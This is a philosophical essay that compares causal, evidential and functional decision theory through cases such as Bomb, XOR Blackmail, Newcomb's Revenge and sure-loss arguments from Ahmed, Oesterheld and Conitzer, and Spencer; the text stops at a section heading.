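In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option would give her, she should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle. When nothing is uncertain, we don't need to calculate expected utility, so the principle seems to avoid the dispute over which probabilities to use in that calculation.

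MacAskill tests FDT against the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor predicted her choice by simulating her. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. His error rate is one in a trillion trillion. He left a note saying that he predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

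Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Taking Left would not remove the bomb, and learning that she had taken Left would not make her doubt that the bomb was there. If she assigns probability 1 to a state *s*, then P(*s* given *a*) and P(*s* given do(*a*)) are both 1 for either box. Both formulas then reduce to u(*a*, *s*), the payoff of the act in the state she has observed, and she picks the act with the larger payoff.

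FDT's formula does not reduce in this way. An FDT agent supposes that her algorithm outputs "Left" when she sees the bomb. Under that supposition, the simulation also output "Left", so the box is almost certainly empty and she saves $100. She therefore takes Left, knowing that it will kill her. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than the worst implications of EDT or CDT.

Both CDT and EDT satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, so several readers overstated the problem when they objected that the principle assumes CDT. But the principle does contain a supposition rule, which is to hold the observed state fixed whichever option we consider. FDT rejects that rule whenever somebody has predicted how the agent would respond to what she now observes.

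MacAskill anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of any fact about the world. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that we could write a similar principle for near-certainty. But the near-certain version would cause trouble for EDT. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an agent looking at an empty box would seem to see a bomb. An agent who seems to see one is then almost sure that it is real. But if she learned that she had taken Left, she would have to believe either that she had misperceived the box or that the predictor had made a far rarer mistake. She would conclude that the chance of a bomb was only about one in a quadrillion. Few people would pay $100 to avoid so small a risk, so EDT would usually recommend Left, while CDT would still recommend Right.

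### Scoring the whole policy

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that updateless decision theory (UDT), the forerunner of FDT, has a clear standard of success. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the prior. We can write a policy's score as follows:

Score = Σ P(*o* given the policy) × U(*o*, the policy)

Here *o* is something the agent might observe, and U is her average utility if she observes it and then follows the policy. The table applies this to Bomb, assuming everyone takes Left if it is visibly empty.

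| | Would take Left on seeing a bomb | Would take Right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a bomb | One in a trillion trillion | Almost 100% |
| Result after seeing a bomb | Burns to death | Loses $100 |
| Result after seeing no bomb | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

By this measure, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for the agent than losing about 100 trillion trillion dollars. But among agents who see a bomb, those who take Right do far better.

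Some readers thought that weighing death against $100 relies on people's fear of tiny risks of disaster. One suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, people who would take Left even on seeing the fine lose $10 on average, and people who would take Right lose $99. But anyone who sees the fine in Left loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. The advice to take Left is less shocking in this version, but the two measures still disagree.

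Demski says MacAskill's objection is like complaining that a good gambling strategy sometimes loses. A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* for MIRI likens it to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed. Both comparisons leave out that the agent in Bomb still has a choice to make after learning that she is in the unlucky case, whereas the gambler has already placed her bet and the passengers have already boarded.

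The same commenter offers a better comparison. A predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you win, he pays only if he predicted that you would have paid after losing. People who pay their losses gain an average of 50 cents per bet, while people who don't pay gain nothing. Yet after a loss, you are certain to be better off keeping the dollar, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep it. Many people think they should pay, though perhaps because they regard a lost bet as a debt.

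### How agents get into a problem

Demski defends his use of the prior with a rule about stating problems. Whoever states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and we should score agents by how well they deal with that construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the simulation and the predictor's error rate, so the score has to count all the agents who never see a bomb. If MacAskill had described only a visible bomb and a $100 charge, with no predictor, FDT would recommend Right. Demski notes that the two versions are the same problem according to CDT and EDT, but radically different according to FDT.

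It is reasonable to require a construction, since we can't calculate an average result for a case without knowing who ends up in it. Requiring one can also reveal cases that never arise. If the predictor were perfect, an agent who would take Left on seeing the bomb would never see it, so we would have no result to record.

MacAskill does describe how agents come to face the choice in Bomb. We can accept every detail of his description and still average over only the people who see a bomb, rather than everyone the predictor examined. Demski's rule requires us to describe how agents come to face a choice, but we need a further reason to make the score depend on agents who never faced it.

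### Two sandwiches

MacAskill objects to Demski's standard with an example. He used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both, he found that he prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility according to his prior, but he should obviously choose hummus. He concludes that expected utility according to the prior is a poor standard.

Demski answers that the standard applies to policies, which can specify different choices depending on what is discovered. Suppose MacAskill was initially 70% confident that he would prefer avocado, and suppose the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 and the other is worth 6.

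| Policy | Score according to the prior |
|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
| Always choose hummus | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 |
| Choose whichever he turns out to prefer | 10 |

Under the best policy, MacAskill eats hummus after discovering that he prefers it. Demski's answer succeeds, and it also shows when his measure differs from ordinary updating on evidence. MacAskill's policy doesn't affect what he discovers about his tastes, so he can find the best policy by choosing the best response to each discovery separately. In Bomb, an agent's response to seeing a bomb changes how likely she is to see one, so the response that is best once she has seen it may not be part of the best policy.

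### What the simulation sees

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on his essay distinguishes two possibilities. If the simulation saw an empty box, it took Left, as anyone would. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a rare mistake. Her response to the bomb has no bearing on what the simulation did, because the simulation did not see a bomb. UDT recommends that she take Right, as MacAskill does.

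If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about herself, she might reason that the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice matters only if she is real, and she would therefore take Right. The commenter says UDT can't allow for this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another reader pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. The commenter agreed, but replied that the agent made no such commitment and can still think it rational to take Right.

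Taking Left can also be defended in this version. The simulation always sees a bomb, but a real person who would take Left almost never does. An agent who sees a bomb and knows she would take Left can therefore be almost certain that she is the simulation, and that her choice will leave the real person's box empty. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her, since she doesn't know whether taking Left would burn her or save someone else $100.

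The ambiguity is easy to remove. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that Bomb is underspecified, and rewrites it. In the new version, the safe box no longer costs $100 but contains a glitter bomb, which would take the agent hours to clean up. The predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb, and he need not have simulated her. If he used some other method, she can be sure she is real. Guaranteed Payoffs then applies, and FDT still recommends Left.

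### A letter about termites

Soares and Levinstein's blackmail letter shows the effect of timing more clearly, because we can compare everyone's losses in dollars. They call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. As before, termites would cost the homeowner $1,000,000, and the predictor writes to ask for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor is perfect. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter only if her house is sound, and one who would refuse gets it only if her house has termites. The following figures are for 10,000 homeowners of each kind:

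| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Homeowners who get the letter | 9,900 | 100 |
| Average loss among those who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all homeowners | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Among people who received the letter, payers do $999,000 better. Among everyone, refusers do $990 better on average, because both groups have the same number of infested houses and only payers send money to the blackmailer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates an expected loss of $11,000 for payers. This figure wrongly includes the $1,000 payment even when they have termites, although payers with termites never get a letter. The error does not change which policy does better.

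The reversal also occurs with an imperfect predictor. If he forecasts correctly 99% of the time, half of the refusers who get the letter have termites, so refusers who get it lose $500,000 on average, while payers who get it lose about $1,102. When homeowners who get no letter are included, payers lose about $10,980 on average and refusers lose $10,000.

Before any letter arrives, EDT, CDT and FDT can all accept the comparison between $10,990 and $10,000, provided willingness to pay isn't a sign of termites. The comparison is therefore a neutral measure of the two policies, like the value of the one-boxing pill. Once a letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying and CDT recommends refusing, though CDT's reason is not the average over all homeowners.

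In MIRI's published exchange about the case, Soares's correspondent suggests that refusing is the best strategy at the start but paying is best once the letter has arrived. Soares rejects the second claim. He recommends that the recipient reason as if she had learned nothing from the letter. If her algorithm outputs "pay", she loses $1,000,000 in the 1% of worlds with termites and $1,000 in the rest. If it outputs "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 in the same 1% and nothing in the rest.

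Soares explains why the recipient should consider worlds that the letter seems to rule out. To decide whether to send it, the predictor has to imagine her reading it in a house without termites. If she would refuse even there, he can't honestly send the letter to that house, so he never does. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked." An evidential theorist can accept this explanation of how a policy of refusing keeps letters away from termite-free houses, and reply that the recipient already has her letter.

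### Whose prior?

Demski describes UDT as maximising expected utility according to its own prior, but he also defends taking Left in Bomb as optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. An agent's own prior is broader than a problem's, because it covers everything that might happen to her rather than one situation.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, shows how much this can matter. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, an agent has the same options as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has worked out what she would do in the *original* problem. He has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game. With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows:

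| | One-boxes in the original | Two-boxes in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Being a one-boxer gains an agent $999,000 in the original problem and loses her $1,000,000 in the new one. If she expects to face one of the two, her own prior favours one-boxing only if she considers the original at least slightly more likely. Schwarz thinks neither game is more far-fetched than the other, so we can't say which disposition would do better without more information about the world.

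A reader replied that people often judge each other's characters and trust those who seem to deserve it, much as Newcomb's predictor does, and that vengeful predictors are rare. That is a sensible reason to expect trustworthiness to benefit people, but it is a claim about the world, not about decision theory. Schwarz wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on treating utility as only money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so a CDT agent with ordinary human values might be trustworthy too.

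*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT by arguing that symmetry arguments undermine the scenarios people construct against it. Symmetry might justify ignoring a game invented to punish one-boxers, because someone could just as easily invent one to reward them. But Newcomb's problem is nearly the mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge, so if the two cancel out, one-boxers also lose their advantage in Newcomb's problem.

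### Who draws the tree

Demski's measure also requires us to know how predictions vary with an agent's policy. He suggests representing problems as single-player game trees, which start from the first event and branch at every chance event and every choice. When an agent can't tell two points in the tree apart, her policy has to give the same instruction at both.

According to Demski, UDT picks the policy with the best average result over the whole tree. CDT's advice corresponds to a stricter requirement called subgame-optimality, under which a policy must also be best from each later point onwards. He thinks we don't need to define fair problems in this setting, because it can't represent unfair ones. But we can draw Newcomb's Revenge as a tree, in which the predictor first simulates the agent's choice in the original problem. The policy with the best average then takes both boxes in the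 original problem, so a one-boxer can't dismiss the case as one the method excludes.

Within a given tree, "the best average result" has a definite meaning, and calculating it doesn't require a theory of logical counterfactuals. The difficulty is deciding which tree to draw, and for Bomb there are at least two candidates.

In one tree, a simulated agent sees a bomb and chooses a box. The predictor then puts a bomb in Left or leaves it empty, and the real agent looks and chooses. The agent can't tell the simulated choice from the real one, so her policy determines both, and the best policy is to take Left.

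In the other tree, each agent starts with a random trait that inclines her towards Left or Right. The predictor reads the trait and decides where to put bombs, and the agent then looks and chooses. Her policy doesn't affect her trait, so the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs recommends the same choices.

If the traits match people's choices closely enough, both trees predict the same records of who saw a bomb and what happened to them, so we can't always use those records to choose between the trees. A follower of FDT would want to know whether the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's algorithm. A causal theorist would accept the tree with the simulation when choosing a policy before the forecast. After the forecast, she would treat the contents of the box as settled and start the tree there. An evidential theorist may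 disagree with both even about the second tree, because adopting the policy of taking Left could be evidence that she has the trait that goes with an empty box.

We can use the tree to score a policy once we agree on what depends on that policy. In XOR Blackmail, proponents of the rival theories can agree on a tree, since nobody thinks willingness to pay is connected to whether there are termites. In Bomb and Newcomb's problem, drawing the tree raises the dispute that the prior-based score was supposed to avoid.

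### Options no longer on the table

Even if we agree on the tree, we can ask why its other branches should matter to someone who knows she isn't on them. Schwarz presses this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you know you will never face a similar situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you have already received the threat, and he thinks that of course you should pay.

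A reader pointed out that FDT can recommend paying a blackmailer if the demand is small enough compared with the chance that he mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. Suppose he demands $1, ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and he always threatens people who would pay. FDT then recommends refusing only if he threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. FDT is therefore more flexible than Schwarz's example suggests, but Schwarz replies that some blackmailers are reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and his objection requires only such cases.

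Another reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, is that the person considering the threat might be a hypothetical version of the victim whose response determines whether the real one is ever threatened. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The victim may have less right to be sure if the blackmailer runs detailed simulations. But if the blackmailer has only read the victim's diary, say, it's hard to see why the victim should doubt that he exists.

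Another reader observed that the situations where FDT does worse are less likely than those where it does better. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doesn't think this is the right test. He would compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about." He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

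To use his test, we still have to decide what counts as the same problem. Suppose we compare two people who have received the letter about termites. If the problem includes whether the house has termites, refusing is $1,000 better either way, and CDT does better than EDT. If the problem includes only what the recipient knows, payers do $999,000 better than refusers, and EDT does better. Scoring a choice after the evidence is in therefore doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, unless the evidence leaves nothing uncertain.

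In one exchange in the comments, readers also tried to test Schwarz's objection with a case involving smaller stakes. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back and explains that, before paying him, she had worked out whether FDT would tell him to return it. It would, which amused her so much that she gave him the full $20. Otherwise she would have given him only $10. Fred believes her. An FDT agent returns the $9, because $11 is more than $10. CDT and EDT agents keep it, because $20 is more than $11. The arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but without a million dollars at stake, it seems more natural to let Fred keep what he has already earned.

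Schwarz doesn't claim that such examples refute FDT. He writes that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises.

### Pragmatic FDT

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post, tries to answer MacAskill and Schwarz without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Its version of FDT has four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it.
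2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that match the agent's own decision process, so that corresponding inputs lead to corresponding outputs.
3. For each likely match, find the policy that would do best if it also set the output of the other process, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.
4. Adopt the best such policy if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follow CDT.

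Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem would by default take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. If a perfect predictor has simulated her, taking one box gains her $999,000. If he hasn't, it costs her $1,000. She should therefore take one box if she is more than 0.1% confident that he simulated her. If the predictor instead reads a gene that correlates with two-boxing, she cannot establish that the gene matches her decision process, so she takes both boxes.

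In the post's proposal, agents look for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, testing two processes on many inputs, and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. These checks give people a practical way to decide whether to draw the predictor's calculation as one of the agent's own choices, but they don't give a causal theorist a reason to draw it that way. She can agree that the simulation ran exactly her procedure and still hold its finished result fixed when she considers a different choice. Step 3 requires her to let that result vary with her policy, which is the supposition rule she rejects.

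The post also reinterprets Bomb. An ordinary Newcomb predictor forecasts what the agent will do and keeps the forecast to himself. The predictor in Bomb leaves an informative note, so he must have asked what she would do if she read it, even though she might never read it. The post argues that such a predictor is another player in a game, and compares him to an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The extortionist would lose money if the company refused, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing almost always escapes, but very rarely he attacks one by mistake and it loses its data.

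The comparison works only because the post adds losses for the extortionist, which give him a reason to leave refusers alone. MacAskill's predictor has no stated motive, but the agent's chances are the same, so the comparison still helps explain why someone might want a policy of taking Left. The comparison is harder to reconcile with the post's remark that pragmatic FDT falls back on CDT when others try to extort it through predictions, because the post also says that CDT agents typically pay the ransom.

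The post sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and its author doubts that the word "rational" settles who is right. Calling the case a game doesn't settle it either. Game theorists often require a strategy to be best from every later point in the game as well as from the start. Demski associates this requirement with CDT, and under it a company that has already lost access to its data should pay the $100.

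## Tests by sure loss and by regret

A certain loss looks like firmer evidence against a theory than a poor average, since we don't have to decide whom to average over. A *Dutch book* is a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together are sure to lose her money. Many philosophers regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality, and several critics of CDT have argued that its followers accept them. Computer scientists who study learning use a related test, *regret*, which compares what a learner earned over many rounds with what she would have earned by doing the same thing every time. Both tests refer to something the agent could have done instead.

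### A bet on the distant past

In Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets that Billy offers her on a proposition P. She raises her hand to accept Bet 1 or lowers it to accept Bet 2. P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
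|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does, but that her choices are still free. If she raises her hand, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance. But she can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Under CDT she should therefore take the bet she is certain to lose, and under EDT the one she is certain to win.

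Ahmed described the case to people in seminars and pubs, and all of them preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. People have never agreed that much about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed adds that only an eccentric would believe in an unerring predictor, whereas many sensible people believe in determinism.

But a causal theorist can deny that Suzie passed up anything better. Suppose she raises her hand and loses $1. By CDT's supposition rule, if she had lowered it, the world in 10 million BC would have been just as it was, so P would still have been false and she would have lost $10. On this view, raising her hand saved her $9. Everyone agrees that she was sure to lose by raising it. They disagree about what would have happened if she had lowered it, which is the counterfactual that the test seemed to avoid. Ahmed describes CDT's mistake as ranking acts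 by how they perform across a range of nearby possible worlds instead of in the actual one. An evidential theorist will accept that diagnosis, but a causal theorist thinks acts should be ranked by how they perform in those nearby worlds.

Giving Suzie a third option, keeping her hand still and betting nothing, shows how much depends on this. Both sides agree that this option would cost her nothing. If her probability for P is *p*, CDT values Bet 1 at 11*p* − 1 dollars, so at first she may still prefer it. But once she expects to raise her hand, *p* drops to zero and she would rather not bet. If she expects to keep still, P is again false, so she has no reason to change her mind. A causal theorist who takes account of what Suzie learns while deliberating can therefore keep her from making a losing bet when such an option is available, but Ahmed's version doesn't include one.

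In his post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Wolfgang Schwarz suspects that Ahmed's presentation produces some of the agreement. Ahmed first describes P loosely, as saying that the past is such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. She can make that false by raising her hand, so CDT itself recommends Bet 2. Schwarz argues that the phrase "the actual laws" in the precise version allows the same reading. And if Billy settles the bet by watching her hand, her winnings depend on what she does now, so CDT again recommends lowering it. Without these features, the case looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient world in place of the prediction. He leans towards raising the hand, but without much confidence.

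Schwarz is more troubled by a companion case, in which an agent who wants to tell the truth must either affirm or deny a deterministic theory of physics for which she has strong evidence. CDT appears to favour denial, though Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the agent should surely affirm the theory. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) sets out Adam Elga's proof that no supposition rule can recommend both affirming the theory and two-boxing in a Newcomb problem built from it.

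Let D be the theory, and let H say that the world began in one of the states from which D leads to the agent raising her hand. In the bet on the theory, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. In the Newcomb problem, she gets a large sum if H is true, whatever she does, plus a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Elga assumes that supposing an act never gives any probability to a combination that D rules out. So if she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. To recommend raising her hand in the bet on the theory, a rule has to satisfy the middle inequality here:

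P(H, if raised) ≥ P(D, if raised) > P(not D, if kept down) ≥ P(H, if kept down)

But then H is more probable if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down. When the bonus is small enough, the same rule also requires her to raise her hand in the Newcomb problem, which is the one-boxer's choice.

The proof shows that a causal theorist can't keep both judgements just by finding a better supposition rule, but it gives no reason to prefer either judgement. Fusco, who defends CDT, rejects the proof's assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. In the version of CDT she uses, leaning towards an act changes what the agent believes about the laws' predictions, and the agent may lean differently in the two problems.

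Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that Suzie would win $10 if P were true and she raised her hand, but call this counterfactual irrelevant because she knows that the outcome could occur only if the laws were different. On their view, she should give such outcomes no weight, which makes Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1. Their theory still recommends two-boxing in ordinary Newcomb problems, because the predictor can make mistakes without breaking any laws. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it does so in every Newcomb problem, and Elga's proof suggests that some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid.

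Other causal theorists revise the counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, trace the problem to the standard method of assessing them, which implies that the laws would have been different if a determined agent had acted otherwise. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account on which a different choice would have required neither a broken law nor a different beginning of the universe. Both papers start from a judgement about which bet to take and adjust the supposition rule to fit it. That is a reasonable way to use Ahmed's case, but it treats Suzie's loss as evidence about which rule is correct, and someone who shares Schwarz's inclination doesn't have that evidence.

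### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) let the agent opt out, which Suzie couldn't do. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1). Under EDT and FDT, he keeps his dollar. Under CDT, he uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Because the seller leaves at most one box empty, the buyer must think that at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of being full. By that estimate, the box is worth at least 50 cents more than its price (0.5 × $3 − $1), so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller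 that the box he bought is probably empty.

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem at least makes a profit. Here, on every supposition rule, the buyer could have avoided the loss by walking away with his dollar. The rules differ on whether he should have expected a loss, since by CDT's calculation he expected a gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise this, and suggest that sure losses are more convincing than expected ones because the two camps disagree about what "expected" means.

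Adding an earlier choice produces a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she tells the buyer that he can pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy one. On Monday he thinks about that purchase as an outside observer would, so he expects it to cost him 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, and is certain to end up 20 cents worse off than if he had refused both offers.

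Every theory agrees that refusing both offers would have cost nothing. But on Monday the agent can't choose what he will do on Tuesday. A causal theorist can say the agent did the best he could on Monday, given what he was going to do next. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even someone who followed EDT on Monday would pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. The sure loss therefore comes from Tuesday's purchase, and the two camps still disagree about what he should expect from it.

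They also consider whether causal theorists could dismiss the case as impossible. The seller needs little skill at prediction. If she can tell which box he will buy just 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the other one. CDT then values at least one box at $1.01 or more, though the one he buys is worth only about 99 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors online had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer might escape by tossing a coin that nobody can predict, but the seller could watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed it, and CDT would then advise him not to.

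A causal theorist might accept the loss and point out that CDT's advice about Newcomb's problem also changes once the predictor has made its forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent has lost her influence over the forecast by then, but nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. He values the same purchase differently only because he now has to choose whether to make it. This difference makes the buyer's change of mind harder to defend than the two-boxer's.

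In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying. On his version, a choice must be the best one by the agent's beliefs at the time he makes it. If the buyer is about to take one box, the other looks better, and if he is about to refuse both, both look full. No choice meets the condition, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks the norms of rationality may neither permit nor forbid any choice. His theory then never recommends a loss, but it doesn't recommend that the buyer keep his dollar either.

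Another proposal keeps CDT but has the agent follow the plan he would have committed to before his first decision, so he doesn't pay on Monday. This doesn't help when he gets only Tuesday's offer, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it gives odd results in other cases. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Friday and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, she takes one box, because she would have committed to that before the scan, but if Saturday's choice is her first decision, she takes both.

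The buyer could also stop using a single probability for each box. If he considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range, neither box looks worth buying and he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert (2023) discusses decision principles of this kind for a similar case and thinks the same considerations apply to Oesterheld and Conitzer's. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT but accept that this change would avoid it. The loss is therefore evidence against the combination of CDT's supposition rule and precise probabilities, and we can't tell from the loss alone which of the two to give up.

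Schwarz's post also describes a case by Gallow that fully reintroduces the disputed counterfactual. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose she takes A.

| | Her result | What the other choice would have brought, contents fixed |
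|---|---|---|
| Keeps A | $0 | $40 |
| Swaps A for B | −$60 | −$100 |

Swapping is $40 better whatever the predictor predicted, so CDT recommends it. If the predictor is perfect, followers of CDT lose $60 every time and followers of EDT break even. If someone objects that a CDT follower could have kept her first box for free, she can reply that it contained a debt. Schwarz concludes that the arrangement favours followers of EDT much as Newcomb's problem does, since the predictor puts a debt in the first box of anyone who will swap it and leaves everyone else's empty.

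### The Guaranteed Principle

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to avoid the clash of intuitions about cases by arguing from a general principle. A decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would pay it, and *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would. According to the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to one that forces a smaller sum. This differs from MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, which compares options within a single decision. Spencer derives the principle from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options.

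He applies it to an agent choosing between two rooms. The first pays $35. In the second, she can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor has already put $100 in the boxes. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, he put all $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

Once she is in the second room, CDT never recommends the $40 envelope. The values CDT assigns to A and B always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more. But before entering, she foresees that she will probably pick an empty box. If the predictor is almost perfect, she expects to leave with close to nothing. Spencer calculates that she expects $26 in a less extreme version. She therefore chooses the first room and gets $35, although she knows that the second contains the $40 envelope.

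As in the seller's case, the comparison doesn't rely on a disputed counterfactual, since all sides agree that the envelope pays $40. But the principle isn't neutral in every dispute. Spencer notes that one-boxers might reject it for the same reasons they reject causal dominance. Causal theorists don't have those reasons, so he can still use it against them. He argues that CDT conflicts with a principle its own defenders should accept, and doesn't rank CDT against EDT by how much their followers earn.

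Spencer doesn't think a sure loss is enough to refute a theory, and he argues this with a variation on another of Ahmed's cases. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and a $50 debt if he forecast that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the forecast was right. She can risk $75 to win $25 if it was right, or risk $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

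| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bets it was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, then bets it was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bets it was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, then bets it was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

She knows she will bet on the predictor being right, because he nearly always is. If she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely, CDT values taking one box at −$25 and taking both at −$15. She takes both, bets that he was right, and loses $15 for certain, though another pair of choices would have earned her $25 for certain. Every theory recognises this sure loss and sure gain, yet Spencer, a critic of CDT, finds neither of her choices irrational. He compares the agent at the two stages to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. To call her irrational, we would need a principle that she should choose her acts as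 parts of the best sequence. We would need a similar principle to get from the value of the one-boxing pill to a conclusion about which boxes to take.

Spencer thinks this defence fails for the two rooms, because at both stages CDT values every sequence in the second room above the $35. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, offers a different defence. The envelope is the only option in the second room without risk, so a causal theorist who dislikes risk can take it. Solomon uses a formula by Lara Buchak that reduces the weight of the better outcomes. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that each box holds $50, and a 25% chance for each box that it holds the whole $100. Standard CDT values each box at $50. One version of Buchak's formula squares the probabilities of getting at least $50 (0.75) and of getting $100 (0.25), which lowers the value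 of each box to $31.25. The agent then prefers the envelope, and therefore the second room.

An agent who is tolerant enough of risk will still take a box. Solomon replies that the only reason to call this a mistake is that people who take a box average less than $40, and that causal theorists have already rejected that kind of reasoning. He admits that disliking risk doesn't help in a case like Random Coin, where every option is equally dangerous. Causal theorists who think it irrational to be averse to risk in utility itself need another way out of the two-room case. One is to judge whole plans, which satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in this case but not in every case.

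### Two kinds of regret

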